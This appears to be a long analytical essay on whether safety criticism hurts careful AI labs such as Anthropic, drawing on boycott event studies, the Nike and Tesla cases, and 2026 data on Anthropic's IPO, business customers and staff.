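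Anthropic's limits on military use haven't kept it out of the war in Iran either. Reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the institute, he conceded he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. The reviewers criticized the company for "questionable military engagements" but credited it with holding those red lines.

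Overall, this record supports premise 1. Anthropic's margin is large against xAI or DeepSeek but modest against OpenAI and Google. Most of the worst items against Anthropic have a counterpart at OpenAI or Google, but some of its sacrifices have no counterpart at either.

### Falling short of its own beliefs

Nate Soares, posting as So8res in November 2026, argued that Anthropic does not behave sensibly even by its leaders' own worldview, and he called its public communications "slimy". Heads of AI labs often admit there is a real chance that superintelligence will wipe out humanity, and Soares thinks this obliges them to do everything they can to change the circumstances of the race. But according to Soares, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei about that danger, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high".

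Soares's standard is harder on Anthropic than on a company whose leaders think the danger is nonsense. Meta could build the same model with fewer safeguards and still be consistent. His charge therefore doesn't directly challenge premise 1, because a customer is no safer with a consistent company than with a hypocritical one that tests its models better. But it does bear on whether Anthropic's care will last. If its leaders won't state the danger plainly on television, it is fair to doubt that they would give up a lead because of it. Amodei's calls for the whole industry to slow down are a partial answer, because he is trying to change the circumstances, though he may not be doing everything in his power.

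Mowshowitz is easier on Anthropic. He credits it with bold stands, a unique governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture still inadequate. He also says that Anthropic makes very good models, which is "not entirely a good thing". He thinks the best available lab can still be insufficient, so he can praise Anthropic and still attack its draft bill.

### When the premise holds but the conclusion weakens

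One forum commenter's median guess was that Anthropic does 75% as much harm to the future per dollar it spends as an average AI company does. The commenter thought that most labs give safety about 10% of the care they should, and Anthropic about 15%. The commenter also thought that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that the company still did harm on balance because it made the competition fiercer.

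By these figures, premise 1 is true, and every dollar that moves from Anthropic to an average lab adds 25 points of harm. A dollar that leaves AI development prevents 75 points, enough to offset the harm from three dollars that move to an average lab.

The same commenter also saw a significant chance, though less than 50%, that Anthropic is the worst company of all in its actual consequences. Its greater but still insufficient attention to safety might give people a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation. A median guess takes no account of how bad that would be. Suppose that Anthropic does 200 points of harm per dollar if this fear is right and 75 if it is wrong. The 200 is invented, but with that number a 20% chance is enough to raise the company's expected harm to 100:

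$$0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 200 = 100$$

So someone could think Anthropic is probably better than the average lab and still have no reason, on balance, to prefer that a dollar go to it. Another participant in the discussion thought Anthropic was already doing more damage than OpenAI because it persuades people who worry about extinction to keep quiet and join in, but admitted to being uncertain by orders of magnitude.

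### Careful testing and fast development

None of the 37 indicators measures how fast a company advances AI capabilities. A lab could improve its score every year by testing and publishing more while still setting the pace for the other labs. Such a lab would be careful by the usual definition, but it is unclear whether people who fear AI should want it to win customers.

Anthropic may well be such a lab, as CA23's account of its strategy implies. Several of the institute's reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. One called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Calvin's list includes the company's in-house chip team and its statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. That is true for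 a frontier lab, but Calvin is worried about how fast frontier labs ordinarily move.

A small effect on rivals' speed could cancel the benefit of careful testing. In the worked example, the careful lab has 30 units of activity and does 10 points less harm per unit than a middling lab would, so its care prevents 300 points of harm. Its rivals together do 6,250 points of harm. If rushing to keep up makes them 5% more dangerous, they add about 312 points, enough to cancel the benefit. If the careful lab's example makes them 5% safer, as it would in a race to the top, the benefit roughly doubles. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals.

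Mythos is an example of how hard the two effects are to separate. Anthropic kept a powerful hacking tool away from strangers by holding the model back, but it had also shown every rival that such a tool was possible. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. By the time the institute's report came out in July, similar restrictions covered OpenAI's latest model, Sol.

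## What protests and boycotts cost the companies they target

Premise 2 of the argument is that safety criticism harms the lab it targets. Campaigns against frontier labs are only a few years old, but researchers have studied protests and boycotts against other kinds of company for decades. On the whole, they find that share prices fall after well-publicized campaigns, usually by a percent or two, and that customers often don't react at all.

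In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work*, Brayden King, a management professor at the university, says the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". People buy out of habit, and even those who denounce a company in public may keep buying from it. Many boycotters were never customers. King gives the example of animal-rights activists who boycott KFC. A pause campaigner who has never paid for Claude is in much the same position. King thinks boycotts mainly threaten a company's reputation. In his research, the amount of press attention is a better predictor of a boycott's success than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

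### How an event study works

Companies rarely publish sales figures detailed enough to show what a protest cost them, so many researchers look at share prices instead. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, but it also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with the protest. An event study estimates the return investors would have expected anyway and subtracts it from the actual return:

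$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here *R<sub>t</sub>* is the return on the company's shares on day *t*, and *R<sub>m,t</sub>* is the return on the whole market that day. β measures how strongly the shares normally move with the market, and α is their average daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a long period of earlier trading, 239 days in King's work. The abnormal return, *AR<sub>t</sub>*, is the part of the shares' return that α and β don't predict. Researchers add up the abnormal returns for the days around the event.

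Suppose activists announce a boycott of a company whose α is 0.02% and whose β is 1.5:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −0.40% | −0.58% | −1.60% | −1.02% |
| Next day | +0.60% | +0.92% | +0.50% | −0.42% |

The abnormal returns add up to −1.44%. If the company was worth $50 billion, investors reacted as if the boycott would cost it $720 million. The shares rose on the second day, but that day still counts as a loss under this method because the market's rise would normally have lifted them further.

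A single result like this is weak evidence, since ordinary news can easily move a share price by 1.44% in two days. Researchers therefore average over many events and try to drop those that coincide with other big company news, such as an earnings report or a lawsuit. Even a reliable average measures only what investors think a campaign will cost the company, and they may be wrong.

### Share prices after protests and boycotts

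*Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors* (Soule, 2021) reports that protests by many different movements between 1962 and 1990 were associated with stock returns 1.03% lower than expected. The figure comes from Soule's research with King on 342 protests against publicly traded American companies, all reported in the New York Times. Because word of a protest often leaks early, Soule and King mainly measured returns from 20 days before it to five days after.

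The 1% figure is less solid than it looks. It shrinks a good deal when the sample excludes protests that coincided with other major company news:

| Window | All 342 protests | 274 protests with no other major news |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 11 days | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| 2 days | −0.27% | −0.30% |

Results also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points over the 26 days, so many companies' shares must have done better than expected during the protests against them.

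Returns were about 4 points lower for protests about labour than for otherwise similar protests, and about 5.6 points lower for protests about consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the Times was associated with a further loss of a tenth of a point. Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a clear difference. Companies that the press had covered heavily in the previous year lost less, presumably because investors had less to learn from the protesters. If so, a protest against Anthropic should affect investors less than the same protest against a company that gets little press.

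In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King studied only boycotts, collecting 133 that were aimed at 189 corporate targets between 1990 and 2005. He measured share price changes over a two-day window to exclude the effects of unrelated news. Larger companies' share prices fell more, while those of companies with plenty of spare resources fell less. A high rank on Fortune magazine's list of admired companies protected the share price at first, but it attracted more press coverage of the boycott, and continuing coverage brought further losses.

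This is mixed evidence for premise 3, the claim that criticism hurts careful labs more than reckless ones. A good reputation seems to make investors more patient with a company and journalists more attentive to it. If Anthropic resembles the admired companies in King's sample, a single attack might do it little harm, but a long campaign could do more.

Commetric's *Consumer boycotts* (2020) reports that, in research on 133 boycotts, the target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national coverage. That rate can't hold in general, because at that rate Anthropic would lose half its value after about 70 days in the news. No boycott in King's data drew more than six newspaper articles beyond those announcing it. King also included only boycotts that at least one of five national newspapers had reported, so the ordinary boycott, which hardly anyone hears about, probably costs its target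 less than the ones he studied.

Newer work has similar findings. *Assessing the Efficacy of Consumer Boycotts of U.S. Target Firms* (2019) covers 125 boycotts from 1978 to 2017 and reports a statistically significant loss for shareholders. The loss also appears when targets are compared with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of other companies built to resemble the target. In *Ideology-Driven Social Media Opinions and Market Responses to Polarizing Boycotts* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, share values fell by an average of 1% in the seven trading days after a boycott took off online, and by 2.3% over 60 days. The immediate fall was larger when influential users who shared the boycotters' ideology dominated the discussion. But 63 earlier boycotts that individuals launched online had no significant effect on share prices, so a post that few people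 notice probably costs its target nothing.

Criticism from inside a company may matter more than criticism from outside. Ross, in *The Price of Pollution*, describes a study by Ion Bogdan Vasi and King of environmental activism at the 700 largest American corporations from 2004 to 2008. Outside protests and pressure from employees and investors both made analysts see a company as a bigger environmental risk, and companies that looked riskier did worse financially. Neither kind of activism affected financial performance directly. Pressure from insiders changed analysts' views more, perhaps because analysts assumed that insiders knew more. The study deals with environmental risk and measures inside activism mainly by shareholder resolutions, so it is only a loose guide to what happens when a researcher resigns from an AI lab in protest.

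Investors may also mark down companies that nobody singled out. Soule cites a finding that, during the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, returns fell 2.7% short of expectations in industries associated with labour or environmental abuses. Critics who call building superintelligence reckless might likewise hurt OpenAI and Google financially, even if they name only Anthropic.

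### Sales during the anti-sweatshop campaigns

In the 1990s, activists accused Nike and other clothing companies of relying on sweatshops, factories with very low pay and bad conditions. According to Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations* (2014), Tim Bartley and Curtis Child measured the effects on American companies' share prices and sales from 1993 to 2000. They used event studies for share prices and fixed-effects regressions for sales. These regressions compare each company with itself in other years to control for permanent differences between companies.

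Soule reports a 4.7% fall in sales and stock returns 1.5% below expectations. The only companies that lost sales were specialized clothing and footwear brands, according to Ohio State News' *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists*. The damage to share prices lasted "at least for a while". Companies with good reputations lost a little of their standing, but the reputation rankings hardly changed.

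The main weakness is that activists don't choose their targets at random. They tended to go after large companies and popular brands, according to The Society Pages' account of related work by Bartley and Child. A fixed-effects regression can't fully correct for this if, for example, activists pick a brand just as its popularity is peaking and its sales are about to fall anyway.

The result for specialized brands partly supports premise 3. Anthropic sells little besides Claude, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that hardly depend on whether people trust their AI. If customers punish a company mainly by avoiding the product they associate with its name, Anthropic has more of its business at risk. But OpenAI is also specialized, so this greater risk has little to do with how careful a company is.

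Soule also lists much bigger losses. Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Woolworth's profits supposedly fell by half during the 1960 sit-ins against racial segregation, but that figure came from the manager of a single store. The sit-ins also drove customers out by making it uncomfortable to shop there, whereas posts and open letters about AI safety don't physically get in a customer's way.

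### What happened at the factories

Nike's suppliers are a useful case because researchers can see both what the campaign cost and what it achieved. In *Improving the Conditions of Workers*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) used the Indonesian government's compulsory survey of manufacturers, which covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes in pay and employment between 1990 and 1996.

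At Indonesian factories that made textiles, footwear or clothing for export, unskilled workers' average annual pay rose from $623 to $886, in 1996 dollars. At exporters in other industries it rose only from $824 to $905, so the first group's pay rose by $182 more. Activism can't explain all of that difference, because Indonesia was also raising its minimum wage steeply, and the lowest-paying factories had to raise pay the most to reach it.

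For a closer test, Harrison and Scorse looked only at the textile, footwear and clothing industries. They compared foreign-owned and exporting factories in the districts where activists had focused on suppliers to Nike, Adidas and Reebok with similar factories elsewhere. Real wages rose an extra 20 to 25% in the targeted districts. The comparison groups factories by district, so some of those counted as targeted may never have supplied Nike.

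Economists had worried that higher wages would reduce employment. Harrison and Scorse found that the higher minimum wage did, but they found no sign that the campaigns did. *Moving Up or Moving Out*, a working paper on the same episode, reports that targeted factories were more likely to close but that surviving ones hired enough people to offset the lost jobs. Harrison and Scorse's final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), also reports lower investment, falling profits and a higher risk of closure for smaller factories.

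The campaign did have costs, and Nike's suppliers bore a good part of them. Nike's own share of the world footwear market rose by almost 50% during the 1990s. Labour made up less than 5% of the price of a Nike shoe, so the company could afford to have its suppliers pay workers more. Harrison and Scorse warn that campaigns may achieve less in industries with thin profit margins or no famous brands. They also note that Nike had begun moving production to other low-wage countries, so the gains might not last.

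A company can meet a demand and keep growing if doing so costs little relative to its revenue, which is encouraging for AI critics. Publishing a fuller risk report would cost a lab little. Holding back a new model for months is far more expensive, and halting frontier development would cost a lab most of its business.

### Tesla and the customers who left

The boycott studies mostly measure what a company lost, not where its customers went. Research on Tesla does track where they went. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, lost the goodwill of many left-leaning buyers after he bought Twitter and campaigned for Donald Trump. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly car registrations in Democratic and Republican US counties from March 2020 to April 2025. Tesla's sales were growing faster in Democratic counties until Musk completed the Twitter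 purchase in October 2022, after which the trend reversed.

Gillingham and colleagues estimate that Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales because of the backlash by April 2025, equal to 67 to 83% of the number it sold in that time. Nearly all of those sales went to other companies' electric and hybrid cars, raising sales of those cars by 17 to 22%.

These numbers are hard to believe in full. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were sceptical and noted that Tesla's American sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023. The estimates imply that Tesla would have sold roughly a million cars a year without Musk's politics. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many. The calculation also assumes that Musk's politics neither attracted nor repelled Republican buyers, and one of its two methods extends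 the trend from before October 2022. But even a tenth of the estimated loss would be a larger share of sales than clothing brands lost in the sweatshop campaigns.

A German study found a smaller loss and a different pattern. Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert found in *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (2026) that Tesla's sales fell overall after Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland in December 2024, but rose by up to 30% in right-leaning districts relative to left-leaning ones. Their best guess, reported in IZA's *The cost of taking sides* (2026), is that Tesla lost at least 6,500 sales in the first half of 2025. They found no measurable switching to other electric brands. Their comparison covers only a few months, and some buyers may have postponed a purchase or chosen a non-electric car.

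Both studies show that customers can punish a company severely when they feel strongly and have good alternatives. Tesla offended the people most likely to buy its cars. Anthropic could face a similar problem if safety critics win over customers who chose Claude because they thought the company was responsible.

The American study also comes closest to testing whether a worse rival gained. Gillingham and colleagues found that, without the backlash, California would have been on track to meet its 2026 target for zero-emission cars. So some of the lost Tesla sales there must have gone to cars that don't count towards the target, such as conventional hybrids. Buyers angry about politics slowed the move away from petrol. But they weren't objecting to Tesla's environmental record, so their choices don't show where customers would go if they left a company over the harm they wanted to reduce.

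Boycotts in China are a more direct comparison, but the evidence is much weaker. Front Office Sports' *Nike Sales Fall in China, Competitors Cash In* reports that Chinese shoppers turned against foreign brands that had taken a stand over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Nike's sales on Tmall, a big shopping site, were down 59% in April 2021 from a year earlier. The article names the Chinese brands Anta and Li Ning as beneficiaries, but its figures for Anta are from 2020, before Nike's sales fell. The comparison is also imperfect because the boycotters were punishing Nike for its ethical stand, whereas safety critics usually accuse Anthropic of not living up to its own.

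### What carries over to AI labs

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so a consumer boycott is less of a threat. A company that has built its software around Claude won't usually switch because an employee read a critical article. But businesses have their own reputations to protect. In the summer of 2020, civil rights groups persuaded many companies to stop advertising on Facebook for a month, and Wang (2023) found that the share prices of companies that joined generally rose when they announced it. If investors would similarly reward a bank or a hospital chain for publicly dropping an AI supplier, losing a few large customers could hurt the supplier more than losing thousands of individual subscribers.

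Fast growth makes losses hard to see. Suppose a lab's revenue would have tripled in a year, but criticism reduced it by 4.7%, the figure for the sweatshop campaigns. Revenue would still grow by 186% instead of 200%, and nobody looking at the total would notice. A fast-growing lab may be losing customers to criticism, but a researcher would need a comparison group to find out. Economists could compare counties for Tesla and districts for Nike's suppliers, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and most have faced safety criticism of some kind.

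Event studies won't fill the gap soon. Anthropic's shares were about to start trading when *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared, so researchers had no earlier prices from which to estimate an expected return. Google and Meta have long trading records, but AI safety is one of many things that affect their value. The labs also release models and sign huge deals so often that researchers would struggle to find even two days without other important news.

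A business that needs a top AI model has very few suppliers to choose from, whereas someone who gave up Nike could choose among dozens of shoe brands. Having so few options probably raises the share of lost customers who move to another frontier lab. It may also make customers reluctant to leave, which would reduce the targeted lab's losses.

The biggest gap in this research is that none of the studies measures whether skilled employees quit because critics persuaded them that their company was doing harm. The studies measure only sales, share prices, wages and the number of factory jobs. Shoe companies could replace most of their workers, but a frontier lab depends on a small number of researchers, many of whom joined because of its mission. Studies of sales and share prices could therefore miss the most serious harm to a careful lab.

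Most of these campaigns also asked companies to change their business practices rather than their products. Pause campaigners object to the product, and the closest parallel may be the nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York. Local opinion favoured the plant at first. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, protesters shifted the debate from energy to safety. Investors lost confidence, costs rose, and the Long Island Lighting Company abandoned the project.

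## What safety criticism has cost AI labs in customers, money and staff

*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its three sentences, the signatories contrast Anthropic's warnings with its conduct, complain that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". In a short preamble, they say they single out Anthropic because, although its rivals are in the same race, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead.

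The statement was deliberately timed before Anthropic's share sale, and the Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presented it as a challenge to the company's safety branding. The group also objected, Constantin reported, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that charge some support. It concludes from the share-sale filing that self-improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it.

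The coalition is an unusual mix. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal. Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, who want to halt frontier development, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon's signature hardly counts as safety criticism in the sense used here. Six days later the list had passed 1,000 names, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

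A few backers have had ties to rival labs. Igor Babuschkin, who now runs River AI, co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI on safety. Anyone who fears that attacks on Anthropic help xAI will notice these ties, but most of the prominent signatories are professors, writers and campaigners with no obvious stake in xAI's success. The ties also don't affect whether the charges about Anthropic's policy and lobbying are true.

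The signatories don't ask anyone to sell shares, resign or cancel a subscription. If the statement harmed Anthropic, it did so only through bad publicity.

### Investors and the share sale

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, and trading opened at $111.50 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

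The share sale is a poor test of whether investors ignored the critics, though some of them probably did. Banks collect orders for a new share issue before trading starts. On 13 November, five days before the statement, Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, described this issue as oversubscribed, meaning that investors had already asked for more shares than Anthropic was selling. Anthropic had probably secured most of the $81.3 billion before anyone read the statement.

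Banks usually price new shares somewhat below what they expect the market to pay, so that the first buyers make a profit. The 17% first-day rise shows that investors would pay more than the offer price, but it doesn't show how high the price would have gone without the statement.

On the day of Anthropic's debut, major US indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI. Anthropic's shares fell about 13% between the opening trade and the close. That loss could reflect the falling market, early buyers taking their profits or second thoughts about the company. Without earlier share prices, an event study can't separate these causes.

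If the statement lowered the closing price by 1%, about the typical loss in the boycott research, the shares would otherwise have closed at about $98. That one-dollar difference would be too small to detect on a day when the price moved by more than $14, but it would amount to a large sum across the whole company. Hiscott and Hendrycks give Anthropic's value at the offer price as $1.5 trillion, which makes it about $1.75 trillion at the close. One percent of that is $17.5 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

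Even so, a $17.5 billion loss for shareholders would have little effect on the lab itself. Anthropic had already sold its new shares at $83. If the offer price had been 1% lower, it would have had to sell about 10 million more shares to raise the same sum. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so existing owners would have given up an extra 0.05% of the company. Shareholders also could not easily use a falling price to change Anthropic's course. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

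Criticism matters for premise 2 only if it reduces a lab's capacity to train models and do safety research. A small fall in the share price hardly affects that capacity, but a large one could. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale but had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it depends heavily on future sales and investors' goodwill. If critics persuaded investors to stop funding the company, it might have to give up its place among the leading labs, though the share sale suggests that investors are far from doing so.

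The statement also contained little that an attentive investor didn't already know. Anthropic had told investors in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the rewrite of its scaling policy had been public for nine months. Investors might react more to criticism that reveals something new, such as an undisclosed accident.

### Revenue and business customers

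Stan gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as much as in all of 2025, and about $11.6 billion in the second. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Rike and Buchanan, though companies don't all count sales through partners in the same way.

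The critics' most concrete complaint, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, dates from late February. Anthropic grew fastest in the following quarter. Customers didn't leave in large numbers over the scaling policy, and most had probably never heard of it.

Growth did slow in the third quarter, from about 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors' models for a while. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and customers had trouble with the data storage rules for Fable, Anthropic's top model. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. None of these reasons is safety criticism, but he is interpreting the figures and hasn't measured how much each reason contributed.

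More detailed evidence comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses for many American businesses. Each month its economists track how many of those businesses paid for AI and which developers they paid. The table combines figures from *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) with the overall figure for September from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

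| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% | n/a |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% | nearly 56% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, and the dispute over Anthropic's leaked draft bill followed in October. Anthropic's figure rose by 1.1 percentage points that month, while OpenAI's stayed flat. If the two episodes had driven away a tenth of Anthropic's business customers, its figure would have fallen by more than four points. Anthropic's growth had stalled between July and September, but the slowdown began before Coxon resigned. By 24 August, Kitson was reporting that OpenAI had started to regain ground. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, attributed the change to developers liking OpenAI's latest products, and to Fable's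 price and data rules.

There is fairly good evidence that the autumn's criticism did not cause a large, sudden loss of business customers, but much weaker evidence about small losses. Anthropic's figure rose by about 1.5 points a month between May and July, and barely moved between July and September. Without the criticism, October's rise might have been anywhere between those two rates. The actual rise was 1.1 points, so the criticism could have reduced it by up to 0.4 points, or nearly 1% of Anthropic's customers in the sample. It could also have had no effect, or the publicity could have brought in customers.

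Ramp's count could also miss a change in how much customers spend. The percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% must pay both companies, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample. These businesses could move most of their work from Claude to an OpenAI model without closing their accounts, and Ramp would still count them as customers of both. Anthropic was gaining customers faster than OpenAI in October, but Kharazian reports that businesses' spending on usage grew by only 0.5% at Anthropic that month, compared with 2.1% at OpenAI.

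One percent of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. If one of them left Anthropic because a director was worried about its safety record, Anthropic would lose a lot of money, but the adoption figure would hardly change. Ramp's data also leaves out many large corporations that manage expenses through other systems.

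Business buyers seem to care little about safety ratings. SpaceXAI, which sells Elon Musk's Grok models, grew fastest in October, when the share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Musk's xAI had received the third-lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's July safety index. Kharazian credits the growth to a good coding tool and a popular agent, and finds no sign that Musk's politics will drive businesses away. If businesses will buy from a lab rated this poorly on safety, they seem unlikely to leave a better-rated lab because someone has called it unsafe.

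Criticism of Anthropic's data retention may already have lost the company business. Anthropic told customers that it would keep their Fable data for 30 days, and Kitson and Mowshowitz both list data retention among the model's problems. A manager who has to protect confidential files has a practical reason to object to that policy, but much less reason to act on an argument about whether Anthropic should have kept its pause commitment.

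Growth in the whole market also makes small losses harder to see. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report by an Anthropic investor, businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times as much as the year before.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Consumers can react faster than businesses because switching chatbots takes a few minutes and is often free. In 2026, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT, and downloads of Claude rose during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. This is probably the clearest case so far of users choosing between labs based on how they seemed to behave.

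The episode supports the general form of premise 2, that a lab's conduct, or what people believe about it, can affect how many people use its product. It gives less support to premise 3, that criticism hurts careful labs most. OpenAI was the target, and it had emphasized its safety record much less than Anthropic had. Some of the users who left went to the lab with the better rating, so criticism of one lab can send users to a more careful one.

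But the new users may have left Anthropic more exposed to a backlash like Tesla's. Someone who installed Claude because Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon is more likely to care about a broken safety promise than someone who installed it to fix spreadsheets.

How much this matters depends on how many of the new users stayed and paid. The dispute put Claude in the news, so some people must have downloaded it out of curiosity. Others may have kept both apps. Anthropic also loses far less money when a free user leaves than when a software company moves its engineers to another model. Because so much of its revenue comes from so few businesses, a big swing in downloads might barely affect its income.

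### Researchers who resign and researchers who join

Coxon's case shows how a lab can attract a researcher with its reputation for safety and later lose him. The State of AI reports that he joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation and later said its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when he resigned, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all".

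Coxon's departure began a wave of criticism, but it doesn't show that earlier criticism persuaded him to go. He had worked inside two frontier labs and could judge them for himself. Criticism may not have caused the February resignations either. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the researchers who left came from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several had been working on safety guardrails. If people resign from a careful lab and a less careful one in the same week with similar warnings, they may be reacting more to the technology than to criticism of one company.

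Many worried employees stay. Anthropic employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development could do so without resigning, and the colleagues who endorsed Coxon's warning also still worked there. Outside criticism may make it easier for them to argue for more caution inside the company. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) thought Coxon's resignation had partly inspired Amodei's September essay calling on the industry to slow down, but considered its proposals fairly toothless.

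There is plenty of evidence that Anthropic can still hire. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind in August were joining Anthropic, and names the senior Google scientist Jeff Dean among them. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists other recruits from earlier in the year, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI; John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein shapes; and Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI. After a false rumour in May that Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, had also joined, people began posting joke announcements that Einstein and cartoon characters had taken jobs there.

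All of this came after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, so that decision plainly didn't make the company unattractive to leading researchers. But most of it came before Coxon's post and *The MisAnthropic Statement*, so it can't show how recruits reacted to either. A list of people who accepted jobs also leaves out those who turned them down.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. This doesn't show that the company has trouble keeping staff, because fast hiring alone can produce the same number. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 2,000 in nine months and nobody leaves, half of its staff will have been there for less than nine months. To measure retention, a researcher would need to know what share of the people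 employed on a given date were still there a year later.

Employee shareholdings also make it harder to tell how safety criticism affects staffing. Employees who expected to own valuable shares had a good reason to stay until the company went public, whatever they thought of its safety record. Some may leave once they can sell, and critics would not be to blame for all those departures. For the same reason, the low number of protest resignations before the sale doesn't prove that employees were content.

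The more serious effect may be a change in who wants to work at Anthropic. According to 新智元, Amodei has warned his staff that a growing number of people are joining for the money rather than the mission. This may simply be what happens when a company becomes very rich, but safety criticism could make it worse, leaving the lab less careful even if its staff doesn't shrink. If ten people who care about safety turned down Anthropic because of what they had read, and ten equally talented people who care mostly about pay took their places, the company's headcount, models and revenue might stay the same, but fewer employees would object when managers wanted to skip a test.

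The same shift could help elsewhere if the ten people who stayed away went to an independent institute or a government testing team, so nobody can judge its overall effect by looking only at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must list the main ways investors could lose money. Anthropic's list is exceptionally long, at 69,800 words in the original filing compared with 15,600 for Meta's public offering, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

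Anthropic's IPO filing lists damage to its reputation, and to Amodei's, among its risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or insist on extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also expects that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

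In both warnings, the danger comes from people who think Anthropic is too cautious, or at least too demanding. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and any political backlash against Anthropic's safety positions would presumably come from people who dislike them. A careful lab can therefore suffer serious losses because of its conduct even if safety critics do nothing, which makes the critics' effect harder to isolate. If a government contractor stops using Claude in the same month that campaigners attack Anthropic, the Pentagon is the more likely reason.

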